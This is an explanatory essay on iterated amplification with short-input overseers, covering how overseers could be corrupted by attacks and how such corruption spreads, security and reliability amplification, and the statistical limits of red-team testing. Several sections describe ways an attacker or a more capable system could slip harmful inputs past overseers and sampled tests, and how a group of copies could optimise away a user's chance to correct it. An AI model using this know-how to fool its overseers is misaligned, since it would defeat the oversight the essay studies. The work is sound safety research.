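# Can overseers who read only short, tested snippets train highly capable AI?

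## The question and the terms it uses

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge well without help. It was developed from 2016 on by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. A machine-learning system improves by comparing its attempts with correct answers or with a score. In chess, the rules determine the score. There is no such score for the plan of a new city district, and even an expert may fail to tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent. Iterated amplification uses human judgement as the training signal, and strengthens that judgement with help from the system being trained.

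The overseer is the person or system whose answers and judgements supply the training signal. In one version of the proposal, the overseer may read only very short inputs, drawn from a set small enough that testers can search it beforehand for anything that might turn the overseer against the people it serves. This restriction makes the overseer safer but less capable. Supporters and critics disagree about how much capability it loses, and about whether it could still train highly capable AI.

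### The training cycle

Suppose a model can already answer simple questions about as well as its overseer. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. The overseer receives a harder question (a query) and splits it into smaller ones (subqueries).
2. Copies of the current model answer the subqueries.
3. The overseer combines their answers into an answer to the original query.
4. A training process uses many such answers to produce a new model, which gives similar answers directly and much faster.
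5. The new model replaces the old one as the overseer's assistant, and the next round starts with harder queries.

In steps 1 to 3, called amplification, the overseer answers a harder question by delegating parts of it. Step 4, called distillation, trains one fast model to do the work of the slow group. The whole cycle is therefore also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In OpenAI's October 2018 account, people break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the previous step's systems can solve, and the solutions are used to train the next systems to do those larger tasks without human help. If the process works, it produces a fully automated system for highly composite tasks, even though there was no direct training signal for those tasks at the start.

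The cycle could build up quickly. Suppose the first model is useless, the overseer consults two copies of the current model on each query, and distillation copies the group perfectly. After one round the model does the work of one person. After two rounds it does the work of three, the overseer and two one-person assistants. After *n* rounds it does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and over a million after twenty, while the overseer's own labour per query stays the same. Real distillation would lose something each time, so these numbers describe an ideal.

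*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares IDA to DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that proposes moves. A slow search calls the network many times to find better moves than the network would alone, and training then teaches the network to propose those moves immediately. The search corresponds to amplification and the retraining to distillation. But as OpenAI notes, methods like AlphaGo Zero reinforce a training signal that already exists, which in Go is who won the game, whereas IDA has to build its own signal.

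HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of the cycle. Pace reproduces Christiano's definition in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man named Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody could run this process. If each Hugh asked ten subqueries, the sixth level down would already hold a million Hughs. HCH is useful as a measure of what the cycle could achieve with no errors and unlimited computing power. If a tree of Hughs of unlimited size cannot solve a problem, there is little reason to expect a model that imitates part of the tree to solve it.

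### Two kinds of overseer

Nothing so far specifies how much an overseer may read, and readers of Christiano's posts interpreted them differently. William Saunders (2018) distinguished and named two of these interpretations in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

A high-bandwidth overseer is a human who has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with an input. The overseer may read as much of the input as time allows and look at the results of delegated work, and can accept any request in ordinary language. The main requirement is that the overseer tries to be helpful.

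A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set. This limit covers both the original query and the results of subqueries, so the overseer may not read a long question or a long reply from an assistant. It may still pass material to other copies of itself without looking at it.

Suppose a tenant sends in a twelve-page lease and asks whether she may keep a dog. A high-bandwidth overseer reads the lease, finds a ban on pets on page three, and notices on page nine that the landlord can waive any rule in writing. The overseer asks a copy whether local law restricts such bans, reads the full reply, and writes to the tenant.

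When the overseers are low-bandwidth, none of them reads the whole lease. The first sees something like "answer question A from document B", where A and B are labels for text that the overseer can forward but not open. One copy of the overseer reports that A has the form "is X allowed?". Others look for the part of B that concerns X by repeatedly cutting B in half, until one copy sees an input as small as "no pets" and another has to say whether a dog is a pet. The copies then pass short answers back up to the first. They need explicit procedures for much of what the first reader simply noticed. For example, no copy will happen upon the waiver on page nine, so one has to ask routinely whether anything elsewhere in the document changes the rule on page three.

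Saunders drew the distinction because people were mixing evidence for the two versions. The high-bandwidth version is easy to believe in because it resembles a large office of sensible people. On Saunders's reading, Christiano was confident mainly in the low-bandwidth version, because he feared that a single harmful input could corrupt one overseer who reads freely and spread from there to the rest. Someone who finds the office plausible and also relies on Christiano's confidence is counting support for two different proposals as support for one. Evidence of failure does carry over from the high-bandwidth version to the low-bandwidth one. If people cannot solve hard problems by splitting them into 15-minute pieces, they will not solve them with pieces of a few words. Success with the larger pieces is weaker evidence, because somebody must still show that each of them breaks down further.

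### What would count as success

"High capability" here is a relative standard. Saunders summarises the goal as producing an agent as capable as some known unaligned machine-learning algorithm, at a reasonable extra training cost. A method that meets this standard is called competitive. The standard matters because if safe training gives markedly weaker or more expensive systems, developers who skip it will pull ahead. The safe method also has to improve whenever ordinary learning methods do, and Christiano wants the share of resources that safety takes up to shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful.

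Saunders warns that he is giving his own reading of Christiano and may have it wrong. With that caveat, he lists what the approach does not claim. Christiano does not promise an agent that

- can directly solve every problem that a human can solve;
- will never take an unsafe, catastrophic action;
- will never act on a misunderstanding of its user's commands or values;
- could safely design successors or improve itself;
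- will be more capable than an unaligned competitor.

The first of these matters most for low-bandwidth overseers. Some human skills, such as translation, seem to depend on seeing a whole text at once. Christiano accepts that the overseers may lose such skills, provided the system learns to safely use outside help such as human translators. Failing to match the unaligned algorithm overall would therefore refute the proposal, but failing at a particular task that people do easily would not.

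The proposal requires the system to be corrigible as well as capable. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word in a deliberately broad sense. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, keep him informed and spare him unpleasant surprises, help him make better decisions and clarify his own preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources. He also wants them to keep doing so. Other writers often reserve the word for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off-switch. An overseer who answers queries is corrigible if it tries to help the person it serves, is honest with that person, and leaves them able to correct the system. An attack is an input that makes an overseer stop behaving this way.

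Christiano expects corrigibility to survive small errors. A corrigible agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want that idea corrected. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, who stay on course after a stumble, unlike people on a balance beam. This matters for amplification because the cycle runs many times. If small distortions tend to correct themselves, one can look for failures individually and need not fear a slow drift that no single round reveals. A later post, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects to this picture and distinguishes Christiano's notion of corrigibility from an original one that has no tendency to correct itself.

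Cooperative intent and capability are separate requirements. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines alignment by intent alone, saying that an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes the operator likes them is still aligned. Knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. This distinction also explains why Saunders's list includes its fourth item. Christiano thinks a corrigible agent will want to build corrigible successors, but he doesn't claim it will succeed. An aligned AI may build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one.

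A group of low-bandwidth overseers can fail in two ways. The group may be unable to do the task, even if every member is honest and helpful. Or it may do the task well but pursue the wrong goal, which can happen without any member having bad intentions. Saunders gives the example of an overseer who has to work out what action the user wants and splits this into two subqueries, one about the user's values and one about which action best fits those values. Both subqueries look harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for an approximate model of the user, and that model may be wrong in ways the user never gets a chance to correct.

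### The argument in four premises

Any limit on what overseers may read makes testing easier but their work harder. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, letting overseers read one more word per input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 10,000. Christiano guesses that a set of about a hundred million inputs would probably be safe, which by Saunders's conversion is about ten words of typical English. The answer therefore depends on what overseers can accomplish by reading one phrase at a time.

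The case for using them rests on four premises.

1. Some set of short inputs contains no attack on a careful overseer.
2. A feasible search through that set can show as much.
3. Overseers who read only inputs from that set can still, in sufficient numbers, reason about anything that a highly capable system needs to reason about.
4. Producing training answers in this way costs little enough for the resulting system to be competitive.

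All four premises have to hold for the same set of inputs. Full pages might satisfy the third premise, but they couldn't realistically be tested, as the second requires. Single letters would be trivial to test but might support very little thought. The first two premises are also distinct, because short inputs could be free of attacks without anyone being able to establish it. The overseers would then be safe, but nobody would have grounds to rely on them.

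The four premises concern the overseer. Even if all of them are true, the model may not be sound, because distillation can introduce faults that no overseer had. One commenter on Saunders's post separates the problem of defining good behaviour in a form that a system could in principle learn from the problem of getting a system to learn it reliably. The commenter sees IDA as real progress on the first problem but finds the second very worrying, for IDA and probably for every approach built on machine learning.

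### From 2016 to 2019

Christiano described HCH in January 2016. He gave a broad account of corrigibility in June 2017 and made the comparison with AlphaGo Zero that October. The idea of a low-bandwidth overseer came from his work on making a group of agents harder to attack than any one member. It was easy to miss there, and Saunders credits comments by Wei Dai, who persistently questioned the proposal, with helping him see it before he published his distinction in April 2018.

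In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published on its website a long critique by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky of the proposal as a whole. Yudkowsky had written most of it by 16 March, before Saunders's labels existed, and he did not direct it at short inputs in particular. He complained that the scheme had many free variables, and that Christiano could answer each objection by setting one of them in a way that seemed to make another difficulty worse. He could find no concrete setup in which everything worked at once. One could make the same complaint about the four premises, since the size of the input set affects all of them.

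OpenAI's first experiments, announced in October 2018, covered only toy algorithmic tasks. From that November into 2019, the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, republished Christiano's posts as a sequence. By June 2019, researchers had outlined projects that would apply IDA to high-school mathematics and to the behaviour of computer programs, but they were not working on those projects.

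## Why an overseer would be limited to short snippets

Amplification builds a group out of copies of one overseer, so every member has that overseer's weaknesses. Christiano uses himself as an example. If a clever argument could convince him to sabotage the group he is working in, it would also convince ten copies of him, so a vote among them would not help.

Christiano also worries about attacks that don't rely on argument, such as trickery, threats and exploiting bugs in the software people use to enter their judgements. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* adds blackmail and the human equivalent of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misread them.

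The problem can also arise without an attacker. Training that rewards a system for winning a person's approval searches for whatever wins it. If some unreasonable outputs win approval more easily than good work does, a hard enough search will tend to find them. Distillation preserves the problem, because a model that accurately imitates a person also imitates how that person reacts to an attack.

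### How corruption could spread

Saunders notes that the first copy may become corrupted by chance or because an adversary put an attack in the input. The corruption could then spread through a tree of overseers who read freely. Suppose a copy deep in the tree reads a harmful passage, stops cooperating, and puts the passage in its reply to its parent. The parent reads the reply, becomes corrupted too, and can now send the passage to its own parent and to every other copy it consults. After a few such steps, the passage reaches the top of the tree, and from there it can reach branches that never handled the original input.

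Larger trees are more likely to contain a corrupted copy. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted during a task, a tree of a million copies has about a 63% chance of containing at least one corrupted copy. When overseers read freely, one corrupted copy may be enough to compromise the whole tree.

A tight limit on reading blocks this route if the attack is too long to fit. The limit has to cover replies too, because the corruption in this example travels upwards, from a copy to its parent. It also has to apply to whole conversations, because a corrupted copy that can send only a few words at a time could still try to get its parent to ask for more, and deliver the attack in instalments. Christiano's definition treats an attack as a sequence of messages, so a long exchange of short messages counts as a long input.

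### Failures that happen by chance

Some failures happen by chance, whatever the input. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Other copies of him would probably not feel it at the same moment, so extra copies do help with this kind of failure. Reliability amplification combines copies of an agent into a group that fails by chance less often than one copy.

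A group needs some such protection because delegation creates more chances for error. If an answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the answer, the answer is bad almost 10% of the time. Further rounds of amplification could push the failure rate towards 100%.

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a voting scheme in which three copies of an AI discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose that each copy is malicious with probability ε, independently of the others, and that two honest copies can always recognise each other's good proposals. The group fails only if at least two copies are malicious, which has a probability of about 3ε², so a failure rate of one in a million falls to about one in 330 billion.

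The same vote makes matters worse when the cause is an attack. If an input corrupts each copy with 90% probability, at least two of the three will be corrupt about 97% of the time. The scheme also requires the copies to be somewhat secure already, because they talk before they vote, and a corrupted copy could use the discussion to corrupt the others.

Even for chance failures, the estimate of 3ε² is a best case. Christiano names several ways in which the vote could fall short of it:

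- Honest copies may be unable to agree. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If copies with different good answers can't recognise each other as right, the group cannot get its failure rate below 1%.
- A malicious member may be much more capable than the honest ones. Two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose control of the outcome, even though they outnumber it.
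- Some tasks need a series of decisions that follow one plan. If the group adopts one member's first move and only that member understands the plan behind it, the others cannot take over when that member fails. They need a plan that they all share.
- Members who spend time criticising one another's proposals have less time to think about the task.

The last of these means that increasing reliability reduces capability somewhat. Christiano writes Δ for the capability lost in one round of reliability amplification and R for the factor by which that round reduces failures. An ordinary round of amplification adds capability Δ′ but multiplies failures by R′. Alternating the two can improve both capability and reliability if Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R. Suppose an ordinary round adds one unit of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while a round of voting loses two units and makes failures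 a thousand times rarer. Three ordinary rounds and one round of voting then leave the failure rate unchanged and capability one unit higher. Christiano considered it quite plausible that real procedures would satisfy the condition, but "definitely not a sure thing".

### Making attacks harder to find

Security amplification handles the inputs that voting cannot by combining copies of an agent into a group that is harder to attack than one copy. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly. In his setting, the original agent answers in about a second, and the group may take a day. Distillation follows each round, as in the ordinary cycle.

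He wants each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. If each round doubled the difficulty, attacks would be about a billion times harder to find after thirty rounds, compared with only 31 times harder if each round added the original difficulty.

The process needs to start from a fairly secure agent, because if random inputs often corrupt the agent, a group of its copies has little to build on. It also has to work without anyone knowing what the weaknesses are, because the designers don't know them all and want protection against attackers cleverer than themselves. It removes only weaknesses that came from the human overseer, not those that distillation introduces.

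Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which overseers solve a task through small messages that refer to data without showing it. If an overseer reads everything an attacker writes, the attacker chooses exactly what that overseer sees. Under meta-execution, a few overseers look at small pieces of the raw input, and the rest see only messages written by other overseers, who want to avoid producing anything that might corrupt a colleague. An attacker has to get harmful content past these writers or get them to produce it.

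In 2016 he called it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all while keeping the overseers cooperative. He expected that even if it did, people would find it hard to tell whether it improved security. He later added in a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. To make the idea concrete, he described three hypothetical weaknesses.

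### A magic phrase

Suppose seeing the words "not playing solitaire", or even thinking of them, makes an overseer fail badly. Nobody knows the phrase has this effect, so nobody can put it on a list of forbidden inputs.

When a sentence containing the phrase arrives, the first overseer sees only a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] refers to words it has not read. Separate copies of the overseer each look at one word and answer questions about it. Other copies use those answers to work out what the sentence means, for example that someone is not doing a certain activity. The group can then respond to the sentence even though no member has read the three words together.

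The phrase could still turn up in a message that the overseers write to each other. Christiano proposes that they vary their wording at random. If a message contains twenty independent choices between two equally good wordings, the chance of any particular version is less than one in a million. The attacker can no longer just send the phrase, and must create a situation in which the overseers are likely to write it despite trying to vary their wording.

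Christiano accepts that this fails for common phrases. He thinks an overseer that breaks down at the words "one more" was too insecure to start with. Even a rare phrase may come up by accident in a very large computation, but he hopes voting can deal with such chance failures.

He also answers the worry that reading every message word by word would be absurdly slow. One round of amplification can split a long message into sentences, and another can split the sentences into words, so that the overseers take the most care over the smallest tasks.

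### An unreasonably compelling argument

Some arguments might convince people without giving them good reason to be convinced. Christiano is thinking mainly of systems more intelligent than humans, which might be able to talk people into almost any position. Splitting an argument into words does not help, because someone must eventually judge whether it is sound.

Christiano wants to split up the work of judging arguments. An overseer would see a question such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and have to decide how to investigate it without reading the whole argument. This requires more abstract procedures for evaluating arguments than reading them and consulting one's intuition. Christiano believes that such procedures exist and that people can make them more accurate than intuition. He considers this largely an empirical question that researchers could test with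 human participants without waiting for powerful AI.

Whether abstract evaluation is also more secure depends on what makes an argument unreasonably convincing. Christiano counts an argument as unreasonably convincing if a person who fully understood how it persuaded them would not think it should have. An overseer could check for this by evaluating the argument and then reading an outline of the evaluation, with steps such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]". The overseer would reject the conclusion if the outline did not justify it.

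The outline may also look convincing even though the conclusion is wrong. If a copy made a mistake inside one of the steps, splitting that step further might expose it. Otherwise, the overseer has misjudged the outline itself. An attacker could aim for this with an argument that convinces the overseer, a convincing outline of the argument's evaluation, a convincing outline of that outline's evaluation, and so on at every level.

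Christiano calls this a kind of fixed point, because each further step of abstraction leaves the overseer as convinced as before. It would limit the whole method, because finding an attack would never be harder than finding this argument, however many rounds of security amplification the designers ran.

He doubts that a plainly wrong argument of this kind exists, and says he has great difficulty constructing a plausible example. He thinks that if an argument survives examination at every level, that is a fairly strong sign that it convinces for reasons the overseer endorses. He is not sure "unreasonable" would be the right word for such an argument.

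But the copies who examine the argument at each level all reason in the same way, so if their standards contain a mistake, an argument that relies on it could pass every level of review. A crude example would be an argument whose success in review is offered as evidence for it, on the grounds that whatever careful people still believe after review is probably true. Each review would then seem to strengthen the case. Few people would fall for anything so simple, which supports Christiano's view that convincing examples are hard to build, but a much more capable system might not find it hard.

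Christiano thought another failure was much more likely, in which overseers could not evaluate arguments through meta-execution at all and had to go back to reading them directly.

### An appeal to a broken intuition

Questions can't be split into smaller ones indefinitely. Christiano suggests that there may be questions that take twenty seconds to ask a person, who answers by intuition and can't explain the answer further. Most such intuitions may be sound, while a few may be extremely unreliable. His example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could make a decision depend on that question.

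Since the overseers cannot open up the intuition, Christiano proposes to change how they use it. They can

- ask the question in many randomly varied forms, so that no single formulation decides the result;
- examine the question abstractly for reasons to distrust an intuitive answer to it;
- count the reaction as one piece of evidence, and not let it settle the matter;
- compare reactions to a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from the whole set.

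These precautions work best against errors that depend on how the question is asked. If every version of the thought experiment causes panic, a hundred variants will produce a hundred panicked answers, just as ten copies of Christiano produced ten saboteurs. Christiano acknowledges that such cases remain. He says that when an intuition survives all of these tests, it is no longer clear on what grounds to call it a vulnerability, but it is also not obvious that people should feel comfortable about it.

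### Measuring the complexity of a query

All three examples assume that overseers can replace a dangerous input with simpler and safer ones. To state this assumption exactly, Christiano needs a measure of how complex a query is. Let k₀ be the complexity of the foundational queries, which are too simple to split further, and let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one overseer. The proposal depends on kₐ being greater than k₀.

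Suppose the simplest attack has a complexity of 60 and overseers can split anything more complex than 25. They can then split a query of complexity 70 into pieces below 60, none of which can be an attack. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. The designers can treat the group as a single agent and build a larger group out of such groups, which again raises the complexity an attack needs. But if there were an attack of complexity 20, the overseers could still encounter it after splitting queries as far as possible.

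Christiano's measure starts from a random choice. He imagines that someone asks him to pick a query at random, and that he may use any strategy that is not actively malicious. He might type a random string, or ask about something that happened to him. Half of the time he follows one particular strategy, which is to pick a random query, think through how a group would answer it, and choose at random one of the subqueries that come up. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this whole process produces the query Q. The complexity of Q is then

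k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit makes a query half as likely. A query of 35 bits comes up about once in 34 billion draws, and one of 40 bits about once in 1.1 trillion. The ban on malicious strategies matters because someone who set out to produce attacks would produce them often, and attacks would count as simple if the measure included that person's choices.

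### When a subquery is simpler than its parent

Suppose that answering any query produces N subqueries, and that a particular subquery Q′ can arise from several parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. One way to draw Q′ is to use the subquery strategy (probability 1/2), start from the parent Qᵢ (probability µ(Qᵢ)), and pick Q′ out of its N subqueries (probability 1/N). Multiplying these and adding up over all the parents gives

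µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because Christiano could also come up with Q′ in other ways.

The subquery Q′ is simpler than one of its parent queries if it is more probable than that parent. The inequality guarantees this when the parent accounts for at most 1/2N of the combined probability of all the parents. In other words, a person who sees only Q′ should have at most a 1/2N chance of guessing which parent it came from.

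Christiano's example is the subquery "when did [a] happen?", where [a] refers to an event without naming it. A great many questions could lead to this subquery, including "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" and "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?". Because the subquery contains little information about the question that led to it, it is much easier to arrive at by chance than any one of those questions.

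Suppose N = 16 and a subquery can arise from 1,000 parents of 40 bits each. Each parent has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so their combined probability is about 2⁻³⁰. Dividing by 2N, which is 32 or 2⁵, gives about 2⁻³⁵. The subquery therefore has a complexity of at most about 35 bits, five fewer than its parents. If the same pattern held for two more levels, complexity would fall to 25 bits.

The saving depends on the number of parents. With 32 equally likely parents, the bound is 40 bits, which no longer guarantees any reduction. With only four, it is 43 bits, so the inequality doesn't imply that the subquery is simpler at all. This is why Christiano says that, for N = 16, each subquery must discard about five bits of information about the original query. He adds that a subquery plainly simpler than its parent may be more probable anyway, because he could think of it directly.

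Random wording helps here too, because Christiano extends the measure from single queries to random choices among queries. If an overseer picks a subquery with probabilities η(Q), the complexity of that choice is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. Suppose the overseer chooses evenly among eight wordings of 35 bits each. Each wording has a probability of 1/8, or 2⁻³, so the complexity of the choice is 32 bits. The three bits saved correspond to the attacker's uncertainty about which wording will appear, so the measure reflects the benefit of the magic-phrase defence.

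Christiano wrote of this measure, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use", and he expected people to find a better one. One weakness is that µ gives half of its weight to subqueries, so anything that often comes up as a subquery counts as simple by definition, even if it is harmful. If many ordinary questions led overseers to ask the same corrupting question, that question would have a low complexity, and kₐ would be low as well. The derivation shows that splitting can lead towards queries that are easy to arrive at by chance, but it gives no reason to think those queries are safe, so the proposal also has to test them.

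Christiano thought a better definition would probably require splitting queries so that the links between subqueries and their parents form a small-set expander, a network in which every small set of points has many connections leading out of it. A small set of dangerous subqueries then could not come only from an equally small set of parents, as it can in the four-parent case.

### Cooperative members, uncooperative groups

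Even if no overseer ever encounters an attack, the group may still work against the user. Saunders shows this with two subqueries from Christiano, one about what the user wants and one about what is best according to those values.

Suppose a woman asks a group that splits its task this way to organise her working week. One copy honestly reports that she values a promotion and evenings with her children. Another, which sees only these two values and her calendar, honestly works out the best schedule for them. It cancels a regular Thursday meeting with a colleague she has been helping through a divorce. She would have kept the meeting if anyone had asked her, but no copy had the job of finding out what the list of values left out, or of checking with her before acting on it. If the group had also considered what she would want to be asked first, she could have corrected the mistake.

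Limits on reading do not prevent this, since both questions are only a few words long. Choosing well-meaning overseers does not help either. Christiano says that the person who splits the task must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimisation take control away from the user, and avoid setting them up. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably manage this today. He mainly hoped that researchers would develop a better theory of what makes a system uncorrigible, which he considered an important unsolved problem.

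He also describes a danger that does not depend on how a task is split. In a large group, some habits and lines of reasoning will spread from copy to copy more easily than others. Suppose that overseers answer subqueries marked "urgent" first and in more detail. Copies who notice this will mark their own subqueries urgent, and soon nearly all subqueries will carry the label, although nobody intended this and it helps nobody. Christiano feared that the same kind of selection could favour patterns that pursue goals of their own. He thought that security and reliability amplification could probably deal with this if designers applied them to whole groups as well as to individuals, but he found the subject complicated and confusing, and said that the biggest gap was a lack of tools for analysing it.

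## What testing for attacks can establish

Christiano roughly estimated how many queries people could test. He imagined the overseer as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who has heard about every problem anyone can think of. A person who makes up a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspected that a little deliberate selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random picking. Two million selected queries would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random ones, so he thought it would be easy to find out whether 100 million random queries contain an attack.

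He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and if it did, he expected that designers could strengthen the overseer against it. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and he wasn't sure where in between attacks would crop up. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts these two numbers into amounts of text and image:

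| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Snippets of typical English can be longer because their words are predictable. But an attacker has no reason to write predictably, and ten arbitrary words from the same 10,000-word vocabulary can form 10⁴⁰ sequences. A set of 10⁸ inputs contains only one in 10³² of these, so something has to stop the other sequences from reaching the overseers.

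Saunders and Christiano also count different things. Saunders counts the members of a finite set, while Christiano counts draws from the random process behind his complexity measure, which produces some queries very often and others almost never. Even if all 10⁸ members of a set were equally likely, 10⁸ random draws would miss about 37% of them because of repeats. A tester who works through a list needs only 10⁸ tests to cover the set, but random draws would need about 2.1 billion for a 95% chance of seeing every member.

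### Testing every input

Testing every input in the set gives the strongest result. If an overseer's answer depends only on the input, and the testers judge each answer correctly, then testing each input once without finding an attack proves that the set contains none.

A human overseer doesn't meet the first condition, because people learn, get tired, and may answer the same question differently next week. Designers could record a person's answer to every permitted input and use the recorded answers from then on. At 30 seconds per answer, recording 10⁸ answers would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

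A program that stands in for the person can test inputs much faster. At a billion tests a second, 10⁸ inputs take a tenth of a second and 10¹⁷ take about three years. But 10³⁰ inputs take about 30 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Faster computers would help little, because each extra arbitrary word multiplies the work by 10,000.

Memory also increases the number of cases to test. If an overseer remembers one earlier message while reading the next, a set of 10⁸ messages gives 10¹⁶ possible pairs, and remembering two gives 10²⁴ sequences of three. For the test to cover everything the overseer sees, the overseer has to start each query with no memory of earlier ones.

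Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, shows that a complete test can find mistakes that a sample would probably miss. Sato measured the largest size up to which a language model solves every instance of a problem, given fixed instructions and always choosing its most likely output. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. If that were the only mistake in the table up to 127 × 127, a random sample of 1,000 products would miss it about 94% of the time.

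Such a result holds only for the exact instructions in the test. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, made no mistakes on problems up to size 15 when instructed to give only the integer, but it failed on a problem of size 13 when told it was a calculator. A complete test of an overseer therefore must hold constant everything the overseer sees, including standing instructions and the layout of the screen.

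### What a clean sample proves

When a set is too large to test in full, testers must sample it. Let p be the overseer's failure rate on queries from the test distribution. The chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests with no failures, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

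Statisticians use the rule of three to bound a failure rate when no failures have been observed: after n independent tests without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that responds safely to all 520 could still fail on as many as one request in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of passing. With 100 million tests and no failures, the bound falls to three in 100 million.

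*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound on the failure rate stays at zero however many tests find no failures. Sampling therefore cannot distinguish an overseer with no weaknesses from one with extremely rare ones.

The rule also requires independent tests. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and an overseer who handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely. By a standard approximation that Kaur uses, if tests come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred million tests count as only about 29 million independent ones. The reduction is even larger when a tester bases each attempt on the last. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as a single trial, because only a fresh start with a different tester would be independent.

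### When the queries come from somewhere else

Finding no failures on one distribution of queries does not limit how often failures occur on another, unless something is known about how the two distributions are related. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the failures lie in a region that contains almost none of the test queries but almost all of the real ones.

Christiano's complexity measure suggests a way to relate them. Call a source of queries k bits more selective than the test distribution if it produces no query more than 2ᵏ times as often as the tests do. It then produces attacks at most 2ᵏ times as often too. After n clean tests, the failure rate on queries from this source is below about

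2ᵏ × 3/n.

| Extra selectivity of the source | Bound on failures after 10⁸ clean tests | Clean tests needed for a 1% bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 bits | 0.000003% | 300 |
| 10 bits | 0.003% | about 300,000 |
| 20 bits | 3% | about 300 million |
| 25 bits | none | about 10 billion |
| 40 bits | none | about 330 trillion |

The bound becomes useless at about 25 bits because an attacker could then send the same attack every time, even if its probability in testing was only 2⁻²⁵. A query with that probability comes up about three times in 10⁸ draws on average, so there is a 5% chance that the testers never saw it. At 20 bits this no longer works, because any query the attacker could send every time would have come up about 95 times in testing. The attacker can still mix rarer attacks into harmless queries, but these attacks can make up at most about 3% of what the source sends.

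An attacker who can freely pick one of 10⁸ equally likely phrases has almost 27 bits of selectivity. A random sample of 10⁸ tests therefore doesn't protect even a set of 10⁸ inputs against this attacker, although testing every input in the set would. Sampling helps only if attackers have limited control over what the overseers read. Meta-execution is meant to limit that control, since most of its messages come from other overseers who vary their wording.

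### Many calls from one task

The risk of failure also grows with the size of the task, even without an attacker. Suppose each call to an overseer independently fails with a probability of three in 100 million, the highest rate consistent with 100 million tests without a failure. A task with a million calls then has about a 3% chance of at least one failure, and a task with a billion calls would have about 30 failures on average.

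Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% requires about 300 clean tests for every call, so 10⁸ tests cover about 330,000 calls. Training could use these up quickly, because each training answer may come from its own group of overseers, and all the groups share the same 330,000 calls.

Voting can correct some of the independent failures. A complete test has a large advantage for inputs that corrupt every copy, because a failure rate of exactly zero stays zero however many calls the task uses.

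### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Testers learn more from a test that finds no failures if they can see how close each query came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to predict failures in language models. These models choose their output partly at random, so a query that they usually answer safely may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

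They used a test set to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries from the same source. They took the ten highest probabilities in the test set, put them on a scale where extreme values tend to fall on a straight line, and extended the line. For one experiment they generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

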